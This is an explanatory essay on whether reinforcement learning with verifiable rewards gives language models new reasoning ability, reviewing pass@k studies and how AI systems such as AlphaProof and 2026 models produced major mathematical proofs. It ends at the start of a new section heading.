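During RLVR, the model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the key, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. If the answers to one question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each answer gets a score called its advantage:

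$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### What many attempts can reveal

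Much of the dispute is about what a model can do if it gets many attempts. Researchers measure this by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With 1,000 attempts, a model has a 63% chance of producing an answer whose probability is one in a thousand, but only a 0.1% chance of producing one whose probability is one in a million.

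In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one answer out of 256 is correct, for example, the estimate of pass@64 is 25%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves 80 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%. But with 32 or more attempts per problem, the base model scores higher, and with 256 it solves practically all 100 problems, while the trained model still solves only 80.

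### The crossing curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. Its mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion, on six tests ranging from school arithmetic to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Other experiments tested models with 7 and 14 billion weights on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. Most of these models had some training after pretraining, because RLVR is less stable and less effective on raw base models in those areas. The largest $k$ was usually between 128 and 1,024, depending on the test.

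The RLVR models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its RLVR version by about 9 percentage points. The trend was the same on the programming and picture tests.

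The table follows one 7-billion-weight model through RLVR on 2,000 competition problems. The scores are for 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other RL algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%. Adding a small KL penalty for departing from the base model left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. In StarCraft, by contrast, such a penalty helped AlphaStar keep strategies it wasn't using.

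Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved before and after RLVR. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23, including all 19 that its RLVR version solved. In a sample of programming problems, an RLVR model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the RLVR model's solutions, though only for two problems. These solutions were similar to the ones the base model was most likely to write itself.

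Distillation trains a small model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. By contrast with RLVR, it improved results at every $k$, with a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a sibling of R1-Zero, beating its base model throughout. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through RLVR, starting from a much larger base model, so the comparison can't show whether the reasoning the small model learned from it came from pretraining or from RL.

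Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR differs from self-play in Go because the number of texts a language model could write is enormous. Almost any text that departs far from the habits the model learned in pretraining is nonsense and earns no reward, so training mostly reinforces those habits. This fits the chess experiment in which self-play corrected none of the moves that had started with a probability below 5%. Still, Yue and colleagues say in answers to readers' questions that they are not claiming RL can never go beyond the base model.

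### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 1,024 guesses per problem, a program guessing at random would get at least one correct answer on about 64% of the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that lucky guesses inflate the base model's score when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, is large. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

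They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-weight language model checked each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier tests, the base model could reach sound solutions given enough attempts. The RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

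Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The RLVR model had at least one for four of its six. Six problems per model are too few to settle the matter. Wen and colleagues examined far more solutions, but their result depends on the model that checked them. If that model rejected sound reasoning because the base model's writing was untidy, it would exaggerate the gap. Wen and colleagues read some of the rejected solutions and agreed that they contained serious errors.

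Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models still overtook the RLVR models in programming. But Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, another RLVR model, kept its lead over its starting model on most versions of a programming test, with up to 1,024 attempts. The studies used models trained in different ways, so the effect of RLVR may depend a good deal on how developers carry it out.

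### Gains hidden by larger losses

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve some new problems, if it becomes unable to solve a larger number of old ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such gains by tracking individual problems. They trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems and tested it on 976 others. Before training, the model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of these. After two passes, it could solve 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it could solve only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems it could solve at the start.

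Some of these changes are probably luck. If a model's ability hasn't changed and it solves a problem once across two sets of 256 attempts, the success is equally likely to fall in either set. Of the 38 final gains, 21 rest on a single correct answer and three on five or more. Five successes would all fall in the later set by chance about 3% of the time. Of the 152 losses, 32 were problems the base model had solved at least five times. The evidence that training makes models lose solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds them.

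Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to how RLVR distributes training across problems. Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. Further training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't add a newly solved problem, and it also narrows the kinds of solution the model produces.

To test this explanation, they trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a form of RL that, unlike GRPO, still penalises wrong answers when every attempt fails. The model learned only which wrong answers to avoid, yet its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. A refined version, which also gives some weight to problems with a few successes, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems. Ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three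 tests, the refined method did little more than preserve the base model's pass@256, though it also improved pass@1 by 9 to 13 percentage points.

Another reply is that most RLVR experiments are too short. According to Wen and colleagues, the paper introducing ProRL, a method for prolonged RL, suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before real exploration could begin. It found new patterns of reasoning with longer training, but also reported a loss in pass@k. Longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, since the models in the two studies above lost more solutions as training continued.

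A curriculum, which chooses training problems to suit the model's current ability, has produced larger gains. Cai, Fang and colleagues trained five models this way, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. They had the model imitate a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on suitably difficult problems.

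Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. The five base models had failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved cases fell to 350, which implies that the trained models failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded.

Part of the gain is due to distillation, because the solutions came from a stronger model. Some of it may also come from learning to present answers properly. Wen and colleagues trusted one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check competition mathematics, yet in this experiment it initially solved only 15% of a fairly easy mathematics test on its first attempt. This suggests that many of its answers were cut off or in the wrong format.

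### Combining separate skills

Researchers can't easily tell from real mathematics problems what a base model has already learned, so some teach a model two simple skills and test whether RL can make it combine them. In one 2025 experiment, models learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately, and RL then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, ran a similar experiment with operations on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 47120 becomes 71204. The other adds three to the first digit, so 47120 becomes 77120. Qu trained three models, each with 1 to 2 billion weights, until they could do each operation almost perfectly, then used RL to reward them for correctly carrying out sequences of two to four operations. In a second version, Qu gave the models 100 worked examples of such sequences before RL. The table shows pass@64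 on 150 new problems, with the results after RL averaged over three runs.

| Model | No worked examples: before RL | After RL | 100 worked examples: before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 99.1% |

Without worked examples, two of the models gained nothing from RL even though they had mastered both operations. Gemma did improve. Qu later found in the training records that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were probably enough for learning to begin.

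Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that RL could teach a model to combine skills without any worked examples of the combination. Using invented biographies, they taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to recall memorised facts and, separately, to find new facts in a given text. They then used RL on questions that required both skills. The trained model stayed well ahead of the model before RL at every $k$ up to 512. RL helped much less when the model had learned only one of the two skills. When the model had instead learned to imitate worked answers to the combined questions before RL, the model before RL caught up with the RL-trained one by $k = 32$.

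The two studies appear to disagree about whether a model needs to see examples of the combination first, but their models started with very different abilities. Before RL, the model that learned from biographies already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar they were, while the models that learned string operations solved almost none. Both results are consistent with the explanation that RL can teach a model to combine skills reliably if it already combines them correctly some of the time. Worked examples are one way to produce those first successes.

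### A few hundred changed words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which changes in a model's behaviour account for its better scores. They ran a base model with 4 billion weights alongside its RLVR version on 120 AIME problems. At each position, a program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. It sampled the next token from the base model if they matched and used the RLVR model's choice if they differed.

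The models differed at about 4% of positions. Using the RLVR model's choices at those positions raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RLVR model itself scored 19.3%, so this recovered 90.5% of the gain. A larger run also measured pass@256.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| RLVR model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Base model with RLVR choices at about 4% of positions | 19.0% | 67.5% |

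This supports the narrower view of RLVR, since the base model could write about 96% of a successful solution. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the RLVR model always did in this experiment, recovered 35% of the gain, so the base model must already have had that part of the ability. But the combined system's solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the remaining 4% amounts to about 250 token choices per solution, each of which can affect everything that follows. Fixed rules could not reproduce these choices. Inserting "Wait" at set points, to imitate the way the RLVR model pauses to check its work, lowered pass@1 to 4.5%.

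Another experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the narrower view, that RLVR only strengthens the base model's existing preferences. If that were true, strengthening those preferences directly should work about as well. They tried this by raising the base model's probabilities for complete answers to the fourth power, which is the sharpening formula with $\lambda = 1/3$. On an easier test, this raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, sharpening brought no consistent improvement. The method can only approximate the sharpened distribution, and it often produced repetition in long answers. Even so, the results suggest that the reward provided information about which choices were good that the base model's confidence did not.

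The combined system's higher pass@256 also shows that accuracy can improve without narrowing the range of solutions. Its lead is statistically clear over the RLVR model but not over the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that these results do not establish whether RL creates lines of reasoning that the base model could not have produced.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside the network. They examined a model with 1 billion weights at 13 points during RLVR, planted mistakes in its solutions to arithmetic word problems, and trained probes to detect the mistakes from its internal state. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a flawed solution as more likely to contain a mistake than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training. At the final answer, however,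 a probe distinguished early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not how it represented errors in reasoning.

This is weak evidence about RLVR in general. Over the period they studied, pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so the model may have changed little internally. The first version they examined had already received 200 steps of RLVR, so they would have missed any earlier changes. Pass@256 also rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, or about three more problems out of 128.

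### New within what budget?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "new". The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write any text, including a proof nobody has found. In that sense, no training can add an answer that was previously impossible. Qu therefore asks whether a model can reach a correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues similarly say that RL might find an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000 by drawing millions of samples, but is extremely unlikely to find one with a probability of one in ten billion.

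Whether RL appears to add abilities can depend on how many attempts the models get. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported that, with 64 attempts per problem, its RL model solved four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model failed. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of those problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

RL can also let a model solve problems it would otherwise almost never solve, by making familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model could already produce every step, but even with 1,000 attempts it would have only a 0.1% chance of completing the proof. Someone who holds the narrower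 view could therefore be right about the individual steps but underestimate what a model can achieve by combining them.

A model that started training on 20-step proofs would almost never earn a reward. It could learn from shorter proofs first, as in expert iteration, but this works only if what it learns carries over to long ones. The failures in Qu's experiment show that mastering each step is not always enough.

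Even if reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has, the trained model is not necessarily limited to human level, because a base model given 1,000 attempts can produce answers that no person has written.

All these experiments used models that are small by current standards. The largest had 32 billion weights, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of RLVR. Most experiments also covered a single subject and gave the model no chance to test an idea, see the result and revise it. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction might help RL go beyond the base model. They also do not rule out that larger models and more training data would change their result, and said they were already comparing DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model.

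The effect of scale is hard to predict from small models. A larger base model occasionally solves harder problems, which gives RL more successes to learn from. But it also solves more of the test problems before RL, which could make RL's contribution look smaller. Language models have solved open problems in mathematics, so pretraining and later training together can produce answers that nobody had found. To know how much of that ability came from RL, one would have to measure how often the base models find the same proofs.

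## How did AI come to prove what mathematicians could not?

In 2026, AI models settled several famous open problems that mathematicians had not, including the Riemann hypothesis. How much of that ability came from imitating human proofs is less clear, because the companies behind the strongest models disclose little about how they trained them. But researchers have described in detail the training of several earlier systems, which needed very different amounts of human help.

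### Geometry without human proofs

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program, learned geometry without any proofs written by people. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and He (2024) explain that very few human proofs exist in a form a computer can check, because translating them is expensive. So they had a computer generate its own theorems.

According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the computer repeatedly added random points to a diagram, then applied fixed rules of geometry until they yielded no new facts. It then traced the proof of each fact backwards to find which points and steps were necessary.

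Suppose a diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, and the midpoint M of the side BC. The triangles ABM and ACM have equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. The theorem that these angles are equal doesn't mention M, so a student trying to prove it this way has to think of adding M, which no rule of deduction supplies. Trinh and colleagues generated about 100 million theorems with proofs, roughly 9 million of which needed an added point or line, and trained a language model to suggest such additions. When their program gets stuck on a problem, the model adds something to the diagram and the program starts deducing again.

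AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. The best earlier program had solved 10, and an average gold medallist would solve about 26. A later version solved 84% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad over 25 years, compared with 54% for the original, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025).

The language model learned by imitating a computer's proofs, so the skill of human geometers did not limit it. People supplied the rules of deduction and the language for describing diagrams. The method needs a program that can work out nearly everything that follows from a diagram, and most of mathematics has no comparable program.

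### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof covers other subjects, including algebra and number theory. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, trained it in stages:

1. A network learned to predict code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. This gave it enough skill to succeed occasionally.
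2. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in many versions. Nature Asia (2025) puts the total at 80 million statements.
3. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and RL made the steps that led to success more probable, much as in AlphaZero.
4. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trained on those before returning to the original.

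A bad translation in the second stage did little harm, because it still produced a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. The fourth stage deals with problems on which AlphaProof never earns a reward. For example, if it can't prove a claim about all whole numbers, it may be able to prove the claim for even numbers, and what it learns from that proof may help with the rest.

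The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems each year for the world's best school students. In 2024, after people had translated the problems into formal language, AlphaProof solved three and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a combined score of 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. The systems solved one problem that only five contestants had solved. But some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours for all six problems.

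Human solutions therefore played a fairly small part in AlphaProof's training. Most of the problems came from people, but AlphaProof found most of the proofs itself.

In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points, a gold-level score. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Five students got full marks, so neither model beat the best contestants. Google said it used new RL methods with data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose RL and more computation during the exam. Neither company explained how it rewarded proofs in English, which no program can check as reliably as proofs in Lean. One published method for rewarding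 such proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2, trains a checker alongside the prover.

### Problems that a model sets itself

AlphaProof still needed a million human problems. Several groups have tried to do without those too, by having a model write its own training problems. Most problems a model writes are too easy or too hard for it to learn from, so it needs to be rewarded for writing problems of the right difficulty.

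In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, one model writes small programming tasks and then attempts them. It might have to predict the output of a program, for example, and the computer runs the program to get the right answer. If a share $p$ of the attempts succeed, the task earns its writer $1-p$, or nothing if every attempt fails. R-Zero, from the same year, trains one copy of a model to write mathematics questions and another to answer them. Here $p$ is the share of answers that match the most common answer, and the question earns

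$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

| $p$ | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in Absolute Zero | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reward in R-Zero | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours tasks that the model can only just do, and R-Zero favours questions on which its answers are evenly split.

Absolute Zero trained a model with 7 billion weights only on programming tasks, yet raised its average score on mathematics tests from about 24% to 39%. Across mathematics and programming, the model did slightly better than similar ones trained on tens of thousands of problems supplied by people. R-Zero raised a smaller model's mathematics average by about 6.5 percentage points. But R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the model's most common answer as correct. As the questions became harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in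 the third, so the model was learning from more of its own mistakes.

A proof checker avoids this. In STP, another 2025 system, a model alternates between proposing conjectures and trying to prove them in Lean. It learns to propose better conjectures by training on those it only occasionally proves. These conjectures provide intermediate steps towards problems that are still too hard for the model. STP proved 28.5% of a large collection of Lean problems, compared with 13.2% for expert iteration on the collection alone.

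All three systems began with models pretrained on human text, and none came close to the best mathematicians. Their results make it plausible that setting their own problems helped the much stronger models of 2026, but the companies haven't said whether they used this method.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$, since most points have four neighbours at distance 1.

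A shrunken grid has more pairs at distance 1. In an ordinary grid, a point has 12 others at distance 5, four along the grid lines and eight on diagonals, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and raises the number of pairs to about $6n$. Larger grids contain distances that occur in still more directions, but the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs should stay below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

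On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof. Mathematicians can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. The AI replaced these with richer number systems, in which every number has $f$ coordinates and each coordinate is a point in the plane. Some of these numbers have size 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to another number moves each of that number's coordinates by one unit. Keeping only the first coordinate of each number therefore gives a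 set of points in the plane with many pairs one unit apart.

In an invented example, a system with $f$ coordinates supplies $1{,}000^f$ points, each with about $2^f$ others at distance 1. Since 2 is roughly $1{,}000^{0.1}$, each point in a set of $n$ has about $n^{0.1}$ such neighbours, and the number of pairs grows like $n^{1.1}$. The real gain in the exponent is much smaller but arises in the same way. The hard part is finding number systems with more and more coordinates in which the equivalents of 1,000 and 2 stay fixed. Number theorists already knew how to build such systems from work on infinite class field towers.

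The new idea was to let the number of coordinates grow. Sawin explains that the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and take more and more points from it. Every choice of system then gives Erdős's old result again, so nothing suggested that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the mathematicians, had tried to build a counterexample from systems with a limited number of coordinates. He had also thought of increasing the number, which he calls "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

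Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists what a person would have needed to find the construction: a lot of time to spend on this problem, a serious wish to disprove something Erdős believed, faith in unusual number systems, and enough knowledge of class field theory to see that the existing results would do. Few people met even two of these conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time mathematicians spent studying the AI's, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a team.

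Mathematicians built on this result in the same month. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) disproved another well-known conjecture associated with Erdős, about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have.

### From July to December

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It implied that such a rule must be reversible as a whole if a certain test shows that it is reversible near every point. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed by computer that a rule in three variables passes the test but is not reversible. They note that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that the model Claude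 Fable did work leading to the rule. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results an internal version of its Astra model found for at most about $2,000 each. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes seeing the model settle a question Yuen had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. In September, an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each, by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down.

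Progress on the Riemann hypothesis came in three steps. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some well-understood zeros, all the function's zeros are supposed to lie on a particular line. If they do, a simple formula for the number of primes up to $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2% (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which puts a weaker limit on the error. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.

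Alpöge contributed substantially to that proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed it the next day. Because Alpöge guided the search, the proof is stronger evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone.

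In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place. Claude constructed a transformation that doesn't. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the five-page proof with the century of research before it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the formal version of the proof passed three separate proof checkers and that its statement matches the original question.

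### How often the model succeeded

The largest set of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those attempted, and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

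The model's 6% success rate was on problems that people had not solved, so its failures on the other 94% do not show that mathematicians are better at them. The failures do show that the model can't settle an open question on demand, and that headlines about single theorems leave out most of its attempts. Willison (2026) noted that, for the ten advances in August, OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid for without getting a solution.

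Most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computation, so a research mathematician's weekly salary would cover many of them.

### Known techniques, search or new ideas?

Some early claims of discovery were false. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had reproduced known solutions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*.

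Search explains some of the results. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and revise programs and an automatic score to select the best. A team tried it on 67 mathematics problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36. One team member thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

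In the unit distance proof, the model searched by choosing between approaches, as a mathematician does, rather than by testing millions of arrangements of points. Arul Shankar read the model's working and found that it ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical when it reached the one that worked. Tsimerman thinks AI may have an advantage here because it can keep going through long and confusing calculations without being overwhelmed.

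Experts disagreed about how original the result was. Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both could be right if the model's originality lay in where it applied known tools.

Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers suggests measuring this by counting the hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. If a hint sequence is $k$ bits long, someone without it could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Ten bits would take about a thousand attempts, and forty about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is a single bit, though a very surprising one. Another would be to use number systems with more and more coordinates. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence is fairly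 short, and that the 2010 proof of a related Erdős conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need a much longer one. On this view, wide reading and patience were enough for the result in May, and a proof that needed a major new idea would have been more alarming.

Gowers also expected AI to produce results soon that would be hard to explain away like this, and the October release contained some. Only 78 of its 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions. One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. Suppose someone wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as a huge class of problems believed to have no fast solution.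 Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

Other October proofs clearly depended on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant field. Two of the AI's solutions used the trick, and papers that developed it, on problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He still calls both solutions deeply creative. Mathematicians also prove new theorems by applying a known method in a field where nobody has tried it, so reusing the trick does not make the proofs less of an advance on what people knew.

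The evidence that AI proofs contain new ideas is strongest where specialists have studied the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have analyzed the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is much harder to judge. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct even if no one can tell which of its ideas are new.

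### What the companies disclose

OpenAI said the model behind the unit distance result was a general-purpose reasoning model, and that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built a proof-search system around it, or aimed it at this problem in particular. The company published a shortened version of the model's working and later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. For the October results, it released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. Anthropic described the model behind the invariant subspace result as an internal research model and said its staff had checked the argument and improved the presentation.

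Neither company has published the text these models learned from, the problems used in RL, or how it rewarded proofs written in ordinary language. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models learned mainly from human proofs, as in pretraining, or mainly from their own successful attempts, as AlphaProof did.

Victor Wang, another of the mathematicians who studied the unit distance result, thinks the model's working probably shows that it used a particular set of papers on class field towers. Wood points out that the model's write-up did not properly cite closely related earlier work. Readers would assume that a person who left out those citations had found the ideas independently, but they can't assume that about a model trained on the literature. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the origins of the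 Navier–Stokes proof had also spread among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Some of the training data may also come from mathematicians working for the companies. Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof for OpenAI, told the research group Epoch AI that models seemed better in some areas, such as optimization, than in others, such as algebraic geometry. His impression was that OpenAI employed optimization experts who had generated a lot of data and used their knowledge to guide the models. If so, some of the models' apparently independent ability in areas like optimization came from human teaching that nobody outside the company has seen.

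## In which strategically important fields can AI learn past human level without human data?

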